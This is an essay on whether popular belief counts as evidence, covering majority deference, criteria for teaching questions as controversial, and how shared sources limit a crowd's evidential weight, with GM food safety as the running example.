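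This argument has limits, because people who have not seen the rebuttal may still have thought about the original objection. If thousands of them find it convincing and the toxicologist sees nothing in it, she may have missed what makes it persuasive, and her rebuttal may answer the wrong argument. Reading what the objectors say would settle that better than counting them. People who have read the trials, including her colleagues, can best check her verdict, so Kelly's reply to Mill supports consulting other specialists more than it supports consulting a poll.

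Even among people who have all studied the evidence, a count leaves out how good they think each answer is. Boyer-Kassem, in *Beyond Numbers*, argues that the number of believers is therefore the wrong thing to report as soon as people can grade the possible answers. In his example, three scientists grade two hypotheses:

| Scientist | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Fair | Good | B |
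| Bob | Poor | Fair | B |
| Carmen | Excellent | Poor | A |

B wins the vote by two to one, but A has the better set of grades. A received Excellent, Fair and Poor, while B received Good, Fair and Poor. With more people and more grades, this can happen even when the vote is lopsided, so requiring a larger majority does not prevent it.

This argument works only if the three scientists mean the same thing by "excellent", which Boyer-Kassem assumes. His alternative is to combine their grades, so he still takes other people's opinions into account. His point has a practical bearing on polls, because when 57% of adults answer "unsafe", the figure counts someone who is faintly uneasy the same as someone who is certain of harm.

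### Pettit's argument about connected beliefs

Kelly's reply to Mill is strongest when the people who disagree have seen the same evidence and are good judges of it. Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony*, argues that even then it is often a mistake to adopt the majority view.

He starts with a witness who remembers a car going through a red light. Most of the bystanders, who had just as good a view, report that the light was green. He compares her with someone who believes intelligent design best explains the order of the living world, and finds that most people she considers as intelligent and informed as herself favour evolution. A third person believes abortion is gravely wrong and finds that most of those she respects disagree.

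In all three cases, Pettit assumes that everyone is equally intelligent, informed and impartial. Each person has reached an answer without deferring to the others, and the dissenter knows all this. He also rules out suspending judgement or settling for a probability, so the dissenter must either keep her answer or switch.

Pettit thinks the witness should switch, because a trick of the light is more likely than a mistake by nearly everyone else. Condorcet's theorem supports this. But he thinks most of us would find it servile to switch our views on intelligent design or abortion for the same reason, and he tries to justify that reaction.

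For Pettit, the difference is how many other beliefs depend on the one in question. The witness can change her mind about the light without changing much else, except perhaps her view of how well her eyes were working. Someone who gives up a belief in intelligent design has to rethink much more, and Pettit calls beliefs like that embedded. A toxicologist's belief that GM maize is safe to eat is also embedded, because it is tied to what she believes about digestion, DNA and the reliability of feeding trials.

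There are three ways to give up an embedded belief purely because the majority disagrees, and Pettit finds a problem with each.

If the toxicologist changes only that belief, the new belief will clash with her others. She would call the maize unsafe while still believing everything that had led her to call it safe, which Pettit likens to double vision.

Or she can change every belief on which the majority disagrees with her. But the majority views can contradict each other even when each person's views are consistent. Pettit shows this with three people and two claims, p and q. For example, p could be "the new protein in this maize survives digestion" and q could be "the new protein can cause allergies if it survives".

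| Person | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| B | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| C | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each person's row is consistent, but the majority's row is not. Anyone who followed the majority on every question would believe that the protein survives digestion, that it can cause allergies if it does, and that these two claims are not both true. "Majorities are not persons", Pettit writes, and their views need not be consistent.

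Finally, she can change the first belief on which she meets disagreement and adjust her other beliefs only as far as consistency requires. Her final beliefs then depend on which question comes up first. Suppose that she rejects p, rejects q and rejects "p and q". If p comes up first, she accepts p and keeps rejecting q, because her three beliefs are still consistent. If q comes up first, she accepts q and keeps rejecting p. The same majority could therefore lead her to believe that the protein survives digestion or that it doesn't.

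### Requiring a larger majority

Pettit proposes avoiding the contradiction by deferring only to a supermajority, such as 70%. If 70% of a group accept p and 70% accept q, at least 40% must accept both, because the two groups add up to 140% of the people. Those 40%, being consistent, also accept "p and q", so at most 60% can reject it, less than the 70% needed for deference. Someone who follows the rule will therefore accept p and accept q, and is free to accept "p and q".

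A threshold of 60% would not have prevented the contradiction. The 60% who accept p and the 60% who accept q might overlap by only 20% of the whole group, leaving 80% who reject "p and q". Pettit accepts that the safe threshold depends on the number of issues.

List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, considers four people and four claims: p, q, r, and "p, q and r are not all true". Each person rejects a different claim and accepts the other three, which is logically consistent. Three of the four people, or 75%, therefore support each claim, which is above Pettit's 70% threshold. But the four claims cannot all be true.

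The general rule uses what List calls a minimally inconsistent set, meaning a group of claims that cannot all be true, although any of them could be if we dropped just one of the others from the set. In plainer terms, removing any single claim makes the rest consistent. If the largest such set among the questions at issue has k claims, deference is safe from contradiction only when the majority must be larger than

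(k − 1) / k

| Claims in the largest set (k) | Share that the majority must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

Every consistent person must reject at least one of the k claims in the set. If fewer than one person in k rejects each claim, there are fewer rejections than people, so somebody must accept all k. As the web of connected beliefs grows, k usually does too, and the threshold approaches unanimity. People rarely agree unanimously on anything in dispute, so a rule that strict would seldom change anyone's mind.

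Any threshold below unanimity has another defect. If 70% accept p, 70% accept q and only 40% accept "p and q", a person who adopts only the views with enough support will believe each claim but have no opinion on whether both are true. List suggests we might settle for avoiding blatant contradictions. Requiring a majority of more than 75%, for instance, rules out contradictions among four or fewer claims, though it may still allow one spread across many more.

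He also warns that a group may agree overwhelmingly on a set of consistent claims that are all false. Reliability on simple questions also does not carry over to complicated ones. Someone who has a 70% chance of recognising that p is true, and an independent 70% chance of recognising that q is true, has only a 49% chance of recognising both. An objection such as "this food will harm people who eat it for years" combines several claims about exposure, dose and effect, so a public that was fairly good at judging each claim could still be poor at judging the whole objection.

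### How far the argument reaches

Pettit shows that it is risky to replace one's own answer with the majority's. This doesn't show that the majority's answer is no evidence, because he excluded the milder response of becoming less confident, which avoids the contradiction. If the three people in his example are certain of their views, averaging their probabilities gives 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q, and 1/3 for "p and q". These figures are consistent, although the majority's verdicts were not.

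List briefly discusses the probabilistic approach and points out that it requires fairly precise assumptions about how other people reached their beliefs, including how reliable they are and whether they influenced one another. A person needs these assumptions to work out how far to adjust their own belief, and a poll figure does not supply them.

Pettit's other assumptions rarely hold when the public disagrees with specialists. Most adults in the 2016 university survey said their understanding of GM organisms was limited, so they were hardly as well informed as the National Academies' reviewers. We also can't assume that both sides are equally impartial, or that each person worked out an answer alone. If an equally informed majority is not enough to make the toxicologist abandon an embedded belief, a less informed one gives her even less reason to do so.

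A layperson who doubts that GM food is safe cannot use the argument in the same way against the specialists. Pettit defends keeping one's view when one's equals disagree, but the specialists have seen evidence that the layperson has not. The worry about contradictions is also smaller when the specialists have written a joint review, because they can remove conflicting conclusions before they publish. Nobody does this for the answers that thousands of people give to separate poll questions.

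## Whether public disagreement alone makes a question controversial

Someone who reports a popular objection has to decide whether to present it as one side of an open dispute or as a common belief that specialists have rejected. Teachers face nearly the same choice when they decide which questions to present to a class as open, and philosophers of education have argued since the 1970s about how teachers should decide.

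These philosophers call teaching directive if the teacher intends to persuade students that a claim is true or false, and nondirective if she intends not to. Aldridge (2026), in *Reading Task*, a guide for students of education, warns against confusing this distinction with the one between rote learning and open enquiry. A teacher can run a lively discussion and still steer it towards an answer she chose beforehand.

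The definition comes from the philosopher Michael Hand. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, objects that this definition depends too much on what the teacher intends. A teacher who nods at one answer and raises an eyebrow at another influences the class whether she means to or not. Similarly, a reporter who means to stay neutral but gives an objection five paragraphs and the answer one has favoured the objection.

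### The behavioural criterion

Under the behavioural criterion, which Charles Bailey proposed in 1971, an issue is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) quotes Bailey's view that controversy is a "social fact" and can arise in any area of knowledge.

A teacher can apply the criterion of public disagreement by looking at a poll, without judging subjects she never studied. The criterion also protects students when a school would otherwise treat a question as settled too early, since they will at least hear the other side. According to the teachers' magazine Tes, supporters of this criterion think that offering a range of perspectives helps students become autonomous.

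The main problem with treating public disagreement as sufficient is that too many questions would count as controversial. Hand rejects this criterion because some people deny that the earth is round, and no school should be neutral about that. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, makes the same point about Holocaust denial. Bertucio mentions a 2014 case in which Californian eighth-graders had to examine whether the Holocaust had happened or was propaganda. Bailey's criterion would permit that exercise.

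Petrovic also asks how many people must disagree. A threshold of a quarter of the public would exclude fringe views, but it would probably include the belief that food containing DNA is unsafe, which around 30% of American adults accepted in Purdue's survey.

The criterion would also close some questions that ought to be open. Anders and Shudak (2016), in *Criteria for Controversy*, quote Hand's observation that many questions with several possible answers are too remote from people's concerns for anyone to argue about them. Few members of the public have a view on which of two fossil fish is the older, but a teacher shouldn't announce an answer if the fossils don't provide one. (Anders and Shudak still think that a question must be in actual dispute to count as controversial.)

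### The epistemic criterion

Robert Dearden suggested in 1981 that teachers should leave a matter open when people can take opposite sides on it and neither side is "contrary to reason", a test called the epistemic criterion. By "reason" he meant the public knowledge, standards and methods of checking that people have developed so far, so an open question can later be settled. For example, people could once reasonably disagree about the far side of the moon in ways they no longer can.

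Hand defended this criterion in his 2008 article *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* As Anders and Shudak present it, his argument runs:

1. The central aim of education is to make students able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. Teachers should therefore show students the evidence for a claim, help them to weigh it, and encourage them to accept the claim if, and only if, the evidence is good enough.
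3. So teachers should leave a question open exactly when people can hold opposing answers without going against reason.

Hand thinks that a teacher who stayed neutral on every disputed question would give students the message that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief". This would, in effect, teach them the appeal to popularity.

Warnick and Smith replied in 2014 that neutrality need not have this effect. When a teacher sets a maths problem and keeps the answer to herself, students conclude that she wants them to work it out, not that there is no answer or that reasons are unimportant. Tillson accepts this reply, but he thinks a teacher would be failing in her duty if she left a student's plainly irrational belief unchallenged.

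The reply is less convincing for journalism. Students know that an arithmetic problem has an answer, and they will probably hear it by the end of the week. A newspaper reader who reads two opposing views on whether a food is safe may reasonably conclude that nobody knows. Many Americans already underestimate how much scientists agree about GM food, so a neutral article could easily reinforce that mistake.

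Warnick and Smith propose "soft-directive teaching," in which the teacher says which view she finds most reasonable, gives her reasons, and asks students to consider why she might be wrong. Tillson worries that teachers would use the same tone for everything. Students might then become as confident that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs as they are that dinosaurs existed. The two positions are fairly compatible if the teacher, or the writer, also says how strongly each claim is supported.

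A different complaint is that the criterion is unfair to people who reason from other starting points. Hand does not accept appeals to scripture as reasonable grounds in moral debate. Trevor Cooling's *What is a controversial issue?* (2012) argues that this approach relies too heavily on reason to decide such questions and neglects fairness, and it proposes a "diversity criterion" instead. Hand replied, and Cooling responded in *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014) that Hand had misunderstood his intention. Cooling's concern has most force where people disagree about what counts as a good reason. It has less force in a dispute over whether a food causes kidney damage, because both sides will usually agree that sick kidneys would be evidence.

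Bertucio argues that the epistemic criterion becomes the behavioural one in practice. Somebody has to decide which views are contrary to reason, and if a society has no shared standards for deciding, the majority of educators, or the loudest, will decide. He is mainly concerned with moral questions, and he grants that scientific ones may be "comparatively unproblematic".

For scientific questions, it is more useful to ask whether the relevant specialists agree than whether a view is contrary to reason. Anders and Shudak recommend a test of this kind, which they call the theoretic criterion. Tillson also relies on expert consensus, because teachers and students usually cannot assess the evidence themselves. He says that if a classroom discussion casts doubt on special relativity, that is a reason to think the theory is beyond those students, not a reason to reject it. A drawback is that schools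 will sometimes treat a true theory as open for too long. For example, Darwin may have known that natural selection was true while other biologists were still divided.

Tillson defends the epistemic criterion only for what he calls momentous propositions, those about which being wrong or uninformed would seriously harm people. He imagines a smoker who learns that he has lung cancer and that smoking probably caused it. When the man protests that nobody told him of the risk, his doctor answers that he never asked. This excuse fails because people who know such a thing have a duty to volunteer it. A writer who knows that a popular objection is keeping people from a useful medicine has a similar duty to say that the objection is mistaken.

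In *Revisited* (2026), Hand surveyed the objections raised since he first made his argument and defended the criterion against one of them.

### The political criterion

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied how American high-school teachers handle politics, propose another test in *The Political Classroom*. They think teachers should present a question as open when it is live in political decision-making, for instance on ballots or in courts, legislatures or party platforms. Bertucio reports that they accept that some of the positions students discuss will be irrational, because students need to be ready for the debates that will affect them, whatever the quality of the arguments.

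There is also a democratic case for this test. Taxpayers on both sides of a dispute fund public schools, and a school that tells future voters how to vote uses public authority on behalf of one side. The test is much narrower than Bailey's, because a mistaken belief can have millions of followers and still play no part in politics. A teacher may simply correct such a belief.

Hand uses "political criterion" differently, for the view that a moral question is controversial when the public values of a liberal democracy do not settle it. He rejects that view because it confuses what a state may enforce with what a school may recommend. As Aldridge's guide explains, a government should not force people to eat vegetables, but schools are right to encourage it.

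Hess separates questions of fact from questions of policy. In an interview with Kappan, an American education magazine, she said that systematic observation or experiment can answer an empirical question such as whether climate change is occurring. She warned against teaching an open public policy question as though it had a definitive answer. A teacher can therefore say that the climate is changing and let the class debate a carbon tax.

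Difficulties arise when politicians dispute the fact itself. In a Hong Kong seminar titled *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?*, Hand (2025) asked whether teachers should be nondirective about questions that the evidence has settled but that still divide a democracy. His chapter for the collection *Teaching Controversy* has the same title.

There is a good reason to refuse such an exception for questions of fact. If a question became open whenever politicians disputed it, a party that disliked a scientific finding could stop schools from teaching it by denying it in a manifesto. The exception would share the main fault of the behavioural criterion, and far fewer people would be needed to exploit it. Teachers can still tell students that the parties disagree and which party's position conflicts with the evidence.

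### Robertson's three kinds of dispute

In *The Case for Contention*, the historian Jonathan Zimmerman and the philosopher Emily Robertson offer a more detailed scheme. According to U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Epistemic Criterion*, Robertson calls a question controversial when most informed people are not yet satisfied that anyone has found the best answer. She then takes four conditions from a 1937 lecture by the psychologist Edward Thorndike and uses them to sort disputes:

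| Condition | Maximally controversial question | Expert–public disagreement | Dispute among experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People disagree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Those who disagree are all fairly competent on the question | Yes | No | Yes |
| The dispute persists and people are emotionally invested in it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matters of public concern are at stake | Yes | Yes | No |

The scheme explains how a question can cause uproar without being open. An expert–public disagreement may be as heated and as important as a maximally controversial question, but the two differ in the competence of the people on each side. A question can also be quite open while hardly anyone outside the field worries about it, as with the dispute in palaeontology about how the dinosaurs died.

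*On Teaching Controversy*, Steiner's 2017 review of Zimmerman and Robertson's book, describes the teaching they recommend. On a maximally controversial question, teachers should present the controversy without directing students to a conclusion, and parents may legitimately ask the school to represent their side. On an expert–public disagreement, such as those over evolution and global warming, teachers should not be neutral. They have "an obligation to let the students know the settled judgment" of the people qualified to investigate. They should also teach respect for the methods behind that judgment, which helps students assess later disputes.

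Steiner complains that the book does not say who decides how much disagreement among experts makes a question maximally controversial. This matters because almost any scientific conclusion has a few qualified opponents. If one dissenter were enough, expert–public disagreements would disappear from the table, and campaigners would need to find only one scientist to make a question maximally controversial. Robertson's own definition suggests a better standard, which is whether *most* informed people are satisfied with an answer. The authors admit that this still leaves borderline cases.

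### Whether to mention an objection that has failed

A writer can treat a question as settled and still discuss the people who think it is open. Tillson distinguishes promoting students' understanding of a claim from promoting their belief in it, and a writer can likewise explain an objection fully while saying that it is wrong.

The most practical reason to mention a failed objection is that readers may already believe it. Tillson thinks teachers should generally ignore views that the relevant experts firmly reject, unless students believe them or are close to believing them, in which case teachers should raise the views to correct them. An article that explains only why a food is safe may not address the particular fear that keeps a reader from eating it.

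A failed objection can also have consequences. If a parliament bans a crop because of it, readers need to know about the objection to understand the ban. Even if it has no such effect, it may be worth knowing that many people believe something false. Tillson quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams's remark that if religion is false, the most interesting thing about it is what it shows about humanity.

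Leaving out an objection may also look like evasion. A reader who has heard the objection cannot tell whether the writer has a good answer, has never heard of it, or hopes nobody will bring it up. This is a particular risk with GM food because so many people already doubt that scientists understand its health effects.

But mentioning an objection can spread it. Tillson says that a teacher should not ask "did the Holocaust happen?" in a class where everyone knows that it did, because asking suggests some doubt. There is also no end to the supply of failed objections, and discussing them takes time and space away from better-supported ideas.

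Whether answering an objection corrects more readers than it misleads depends on how many of them already held it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an article states an objection and answers it. Among readers who already held the objection, 10% give it up. Among the others, 2% remember the objection but forget the answer, and come to believe the objection.

If 400 of 1,000 readers held the objection beforehand, 40 of them drop it and 12 new people adopt it, so the number of believers falls from 400 to 372. If only 50 held it, 5 drop it and 19 adopt it, and the number rises from 50 to 64. With these rates, the article reduces belief only if more than one reader in six held the objection to begin with. (Experiments on refutations give a better idea of the real rates, which will also depend on how well the writer answers the objection.)

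The more popular a failed objection is, the stronger the case for answering it in print. The relevant figure is its popularity among the article's readers, which may differ a good deal from its popularity nationally. Most respondents to the European Food Safety Authority's 2025 survey, for example, had not heard of new biotechnology in food production, such as genome editing. A general leaflet meant to calm fears about genome editing would introduce the subject to most of its readers. The same text on a website that people reach by searching "is genome-edited food dangerous" would mostly find readers who were already wondering about its safety.

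### What the criteria imply for GM food

The criteria give different verdicts on GM food, and the verdicts also depend on which question someone asks about it:

| Criterion | Is the GM food on sale unsafe to eat? | Should GM food carry a compulsory label? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Open, because the public is divided | Open wherever enough people disagree |
| Epistemic | Closed, because expert reviews found no persuasive evidence of harm | Open, because people who accept the reviews can still reasonably disagree |
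| Political | Open only where the safety claim itself is live in politics, and perhaps not even there | Open while lawmakers or courts are dealing with it |

In the United States, both answers to the safety question have wide support, so by the behavioural criterion the question is about as open as it can be. A teacher who followed Bailey would present both answers and recommend neither. She would have to do the same in Russia, where the evidence about the food is the same but a large majority of those Pew polled answered "unsafe".

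The National Academies' review makes it unreasonable to assert that the crops on sale are making people ill, though one can still reasonably say that a very small or very slow effect could have escaped notice. The review also doesn't settle the safety of a crop that nobody has tested yet. A teacher could treat the safety of a new maize with an unfamiliar protein as open until the test results came in, while telling students that the older varieties have a good record.

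Whether to label the food is a different question because the disagreement is largely about values, which a feeding trial cannot settle. Someone who thinks the food is harmless may want a label so that shoppers can choose for themselves, and someone else may oppose one because it looks like a warning.

Whether a question is politically open changes with events. When Congress was considering its labelling bill in 2016, the labelling of GM food was clearly a live political question in the United States. That did not by itself make the food's safety a political question, since a legislator could vote for labels without believing that the food was dangerous. In a country where a party campaigns on the claim that GM food causes disease, Hess and McAvoy's test might make safety an open question too, unless they apply Hess's distinction between fact and policy strictly. Hand's proposed exception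 would matter in this kind of case.

On Robertson's scheme, whether GM food is safe is mainly an expert–public disagreement, but it fits her condition of emotional investment only loosely. Few Americans told Pew that they cared deeply about GM food, so most people who call it unsafe probably have little invested in that belief. This does not weaken her case for telling students what the experts concluded. It may make the teacher's job easier, since people who care less about a belief may be more willing to give it up.

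A news story about a bill to label GM food would therefore treat the label as an open question and the safety of existing GM food as one that reviewers have largely answered. It would give the arguments for and against the label. It would also report how many people think the food is unsafe, since their fear is part of the reason for the bill, and put the reviewers' conclusion next to that figure so that readers who share the fear will see it.

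## Whether the believers reached the objection independently

If ten people each work out a hard sum and all get 138, their agreement is strong evidence for 138. Kelly also describes a version in which only one person did the sum and the rest copied his answer, either directly or from someone else who had copied it. In that case "the numbers drop out", and anyone who knows what happened should trust 138 only as much as she trusts that one man's arithmetic.

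The earlier odds of about three trillion to one against the lone dissenter assumed that the nine others worked separately. If eight of them copied from the ninth, only one independent opinion counts against hers. He is right 80% of the time, and she is right 90% of the time. The probability that he is right and she is wrong is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that she is right and he is wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so she is more than twice as likely as he is to be right.

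Few popular objections spread by copying alone. People hear an objection from a relative or see it in a headline, think about it, and decide whether it sounds right. Their errors are partly shared and partly their own, and the value of their agreement as evidence depends on how much of the error is shared.

### How many independent people a crowd is worth

Suppose that n visitors estimate the height of a tower. Call the variance of each person's error σ² (roughly, the average squared error), and call the correlation between any two people's errors ρ. If ρ is 0, one visitor's error is no guide to another's. If ρ is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the error in their average is

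σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

For m visitors whose errors are independent, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the actual crowd:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, a thousand people count as 1,000/100.9, or about ten, independent people. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so no crowd can count as more than ten at this correlation.

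| People in the crowd | Worth if ρ = 0.01 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.7 |

Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person but leaves the errors people share. Once the individual errors have mostly cancelled, adding more people makes almost no difference. Clemen and Winkler described these upper limits as "remarkably low", and six years later Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, still called the result surprising.

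A similar limit applies when people judge whether something is true. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives it for experts who each state a probability. Suppose that an objection starts with a 5% chance of being sound, and that one believer's opinion would multiply its odds by 1.2. A thousand independent believers would multiply the odds by 1.2 to the power of 1,000, a number with 80 digits. With ρ = 0.1, even a million believers count as at most ten independent ones, so they multiply the odds by at most 1.2 to the power of 10, or about 6.2. That raises the chance that the objection is sound to at most about 25%.

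### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair of people is equally correlated. Real crowds are often much more uneven. Suppose that in a crowd of 1,000, one person works out an answer, 989 copy it, and the other ten each work alone. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.98. In cases like this, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies panels of AI judges, puts the average into the formula, and the thousand people then count as 1.02.

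But the crowd contains 11 separate answers. The formula gives the value of a plain average, in which the copied answer far outweighs the other ten. Someone who knows who copied can remove the duplicates and keep all 11 answers. So finding out how many separate sources a popular objection has is usually more useful than guessing at ρ.

The formula also leaves out any bias that the whole crowd shares. As *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out, such a bias adds its square to the average squared error, however many people take part. Suppose each visitor's guess at the tower's height has a typical error of 10 metres, with ρ = 0.1. The average of a thousand guesses then has a typical error of about 3.2 metres, compared with 0.3 metres if the guesses were independent. If the tower also stands on a mound that makes everyone guess 8 metres too high, the typical error of the average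 rises to about 8.6 metres, mostly because of the mound.

The formula is also limited because it covers averages of estimates, while people who object to GM food are usually answering yes or no. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates the yes-or-no case, with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong together about once in twenty million questions. If the hidden scores that decide whether each adviser is right have a correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. The person being advised sees the same unanimous answer in every case.

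Equal correlation still describes some real crowds fairly well. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) reports that averages of professional economic forecasts improve as more forecasters join, but by much less each time, and that a model with equal correlations explains this pattern.

Measured correlations between experts tend to be far above 0.1. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year. Everyone had the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

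If the errors of the 13 *Time* employees were as correlated as their forecasts, the formula would count them as equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. That number is probably too low, because good forecasters also agree when they are all close to the truth. The formula requires the correlation between errors, ρ, which nobody can calculate until the right answers are known. A poll on a disputed objection therefore gives n but no estimate of ρ.

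### Sharing one body of evidence

People's beliefs can be dependent even if they didn't copy one another. Broomell and Budescu quote a list of reasons why experts' judgements overlap: experts mostly have the same data, they often have similar training and methods, and they hear one another's opinions. Only the last involves influence between the experts. The philosopher Hartry Field made a related point to Kelly. If two people are bound to respond to the evidence in the same way, their answers count as one piece of evidence, even if they have never met.

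*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who base their recommendations on the same dataset. A client who hears the same advice from five of them has some protection against one consultant misreading the data, but none against a mistake in the data. If four of the consultants had simply copied the fifth, the client would not be protected against a misreading either, because the four would not have looked at the data.

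In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004), Franz Dietrich and Christian List assume, unlike Condorcet, that jurors share the same evidence and err independently only in interpreting it. As the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose that a feeding trial points to the truth with probability 0.8, and that each reader works out which way it points with probability 0.7. One reader reaches the truth either by reading a good trial correctly or by misreading a misleading one. The probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. For larger groups, the majority does better, up to a point:

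| Readers | Majority right if they share one trial | Majority right if each is independently right 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 99% |
| No limit | 80% | approaches 100% |

In the one case in five where the trial misleads, adding readers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A single reader has a 30% chance of reaching the truth by accident, but a majority of 101 readers will almost always reach the wrong conclusion. The town came to blame the framed butler in this way, without anyone having to copy a neighbour.

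A second trial with separate samples would give these readers stronger evidence than another thousand people reading the first one. If the new trial is also right with probability 0.8, its errors are independent of the first trial's, and the two agree, the chance that both are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

This weakens the evidence from specialists' agreement as well as the public's. Kelly mentions the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who attributed scientists' agreement partly to their common education in a reigning theory. Many readers thought this made the agreement less impressive. The 88% of AAAS members who called GM food safe should not count as thousands of separate findings, since most of them presumably relied on the same reviews. The National Academies and the Japanese panel probably also read many of the same studies. The case for the food's safety therefore depends on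 how many sound and separate studies there are. The weight of the public's agreement also depends on the separate evidence behind it, which is much harder to identify.

### When independent people still mislead

A head count can also mislead when each person has separate evidence. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, imagines an island where fishermen want to know whether there are sharks in the water. The chance of sharks is 10%. Three watchers stand on separate hills. If there are sharks, each watcher independently has a 5% chance of seeing a fin. If there are none, nobody sees one.

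Three equally competent watchers look for sharks, each from his own hill. They judge independently, and each is right about 90% of the time. One sees a fin and the other two do not. If each reports what seems more likely from his own hill, the vote is two to one against sharks. Counting votes gives the wrong answer because seeing a fin proves that there are sharks, while seeing nothing is very weak evidence that there are none. Even if all three had seen nothing, the chance of sharks would have fallen only from 10% to about 8.7%.

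Condorcet's theorem usually assumes that a person's "yes" and "no" are equally reliable. Lahno proves that when they are not, some number of the stronger reports will outweigh a majority of the weaker ones. His example also holds if false sightings are possible but rare. Suppose a watcher wrongly reports a fin one time in a thousand when there are no sharks. If one watcher reports a fin and two do not, the chance of sharks is still 83%. If false sightings happen one time in a hundred, it is only 34%.

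A defender of a popular objection can use this example to argue that one well-documented case of harm could outweigh millions of people who ate a food and noticed nothing, since they may be like the watchers who saw no fin. But people often blame the wrong meal when they fall ill, so false reports of harm are common. Most people who call GM food unsafe are also not reporting an illness of their own, and are more like the fishermen on the beach who have heard that someone saw a fin.

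A variation on Lahno's example is closer to the feeding trial. If the three watchers stood on the same hill and a floating branch looked like a fin from there, each could judge for himself and all three could still report sharks when there was nothing in the water but the branch.

### What can be said for believers who depend on each other

Kelly thinks lack of independence is the best objection to the argument from widespread belief in God. Nobody believes that the case for Islam would be stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. The extra believers would mostly have got their belief from their parents, so they would add little evidence. The same is true of people who pick up their parents' objection to a food along with their cooking.

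He replies that there are rarely as few sources as in the copied sum. Some isolated societies seem to have arrived at a belief in God separately, and each of them is stronger evidence than another million believers in a society that already believed. Similarly, a popular objection would be stronger evidence if the same complaint arose in places that had no contact. Complaints from bus passengers at different stops, who cannot hear each other, come close to meeting that condition.

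Kelly also appeals to persistence. People who learn something from a common source can later drop it if it does not fit their experience. Nearly everyone learned from a parent or teacher that 2 + 2 = 4, but this does not explain why it still seems true to them. Suppose, for example, ten people hear a rumour from one source, and each independently keeps believing it for a year with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. If all ten still believe it after a year, their persistence multiplies the odds that it is true by (0.8/0.6) to the power of 10, or nearly 18.

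Continued belief in a claim is evidence for it only if people would have noticed that the claim was false. Kelly admits that a critic may compare religious believers to a schoolboy who copies an answer early in an exam and hands it in at the end, which is no surprise if he never checks it. The comparison is fairly apt for GM food, because a slow or rare harm would not show up in daily life. People would then be nearly as likely to keep a false belief as a true one, so years of continued belief add very little evidence. But if people wrongly believed that a certain shop sold stale bread, those who kept going there would find out.

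Repetition can also make an opinion look better supported to the person who first held it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reviews research on networks in which people exchange estimates. One person's estimate can influence someone else's, which she then hears. If she treats it as new information, she counts her own observations twice and becomes overconfident. For example, a woman might tell her neighbours that a new margarine gave her a rash. If she hears a month later that "people are getting rashes", she may mistake her own story for confirmation.

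### How well people notice dependence

Readers could correct for this if they noticed when several reports shared one source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether they do. Participants read short news articles on questions such as whether Japan's economy would improve. Several articles agreed, and one took the other side. The agreeing articles each cited a different primary source in the "true consensus" condition, and all cited the same one in the "false consensus" condition.

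Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in the two kinds of consensus, even just after saying that a true consensus was more believable. They evidently understood the principle but did not apply it.

Invented odds show how large a mistake this could be. Say that each primary source, taken alone, multiplies the odds of its conclusion by 3, and that four articles say the economy will improve while one says it won't. Starting from even odds, four separate sources against one give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 / 3, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. If the four articles share a source, the odds are 3/3, and the reader should be back at 50%. (The four journalists may each have checked that the source was reliable, and if so, the false consensus is worth a little more than this.)

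*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion from Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia, Schwarz and Miller, 2007) reports six earlier experiments on a simpler kind of repetition. When one member of a group expressed the same opinion several times, people took it to be more widespread in the group, even when they knew that all the statements came from one speaker. In the researchers' account, a repeated opinion comes to mind more easily, and people mistake that ease for a sign that many others hold it. People who make this mistake have misjudged n as well as ρ.

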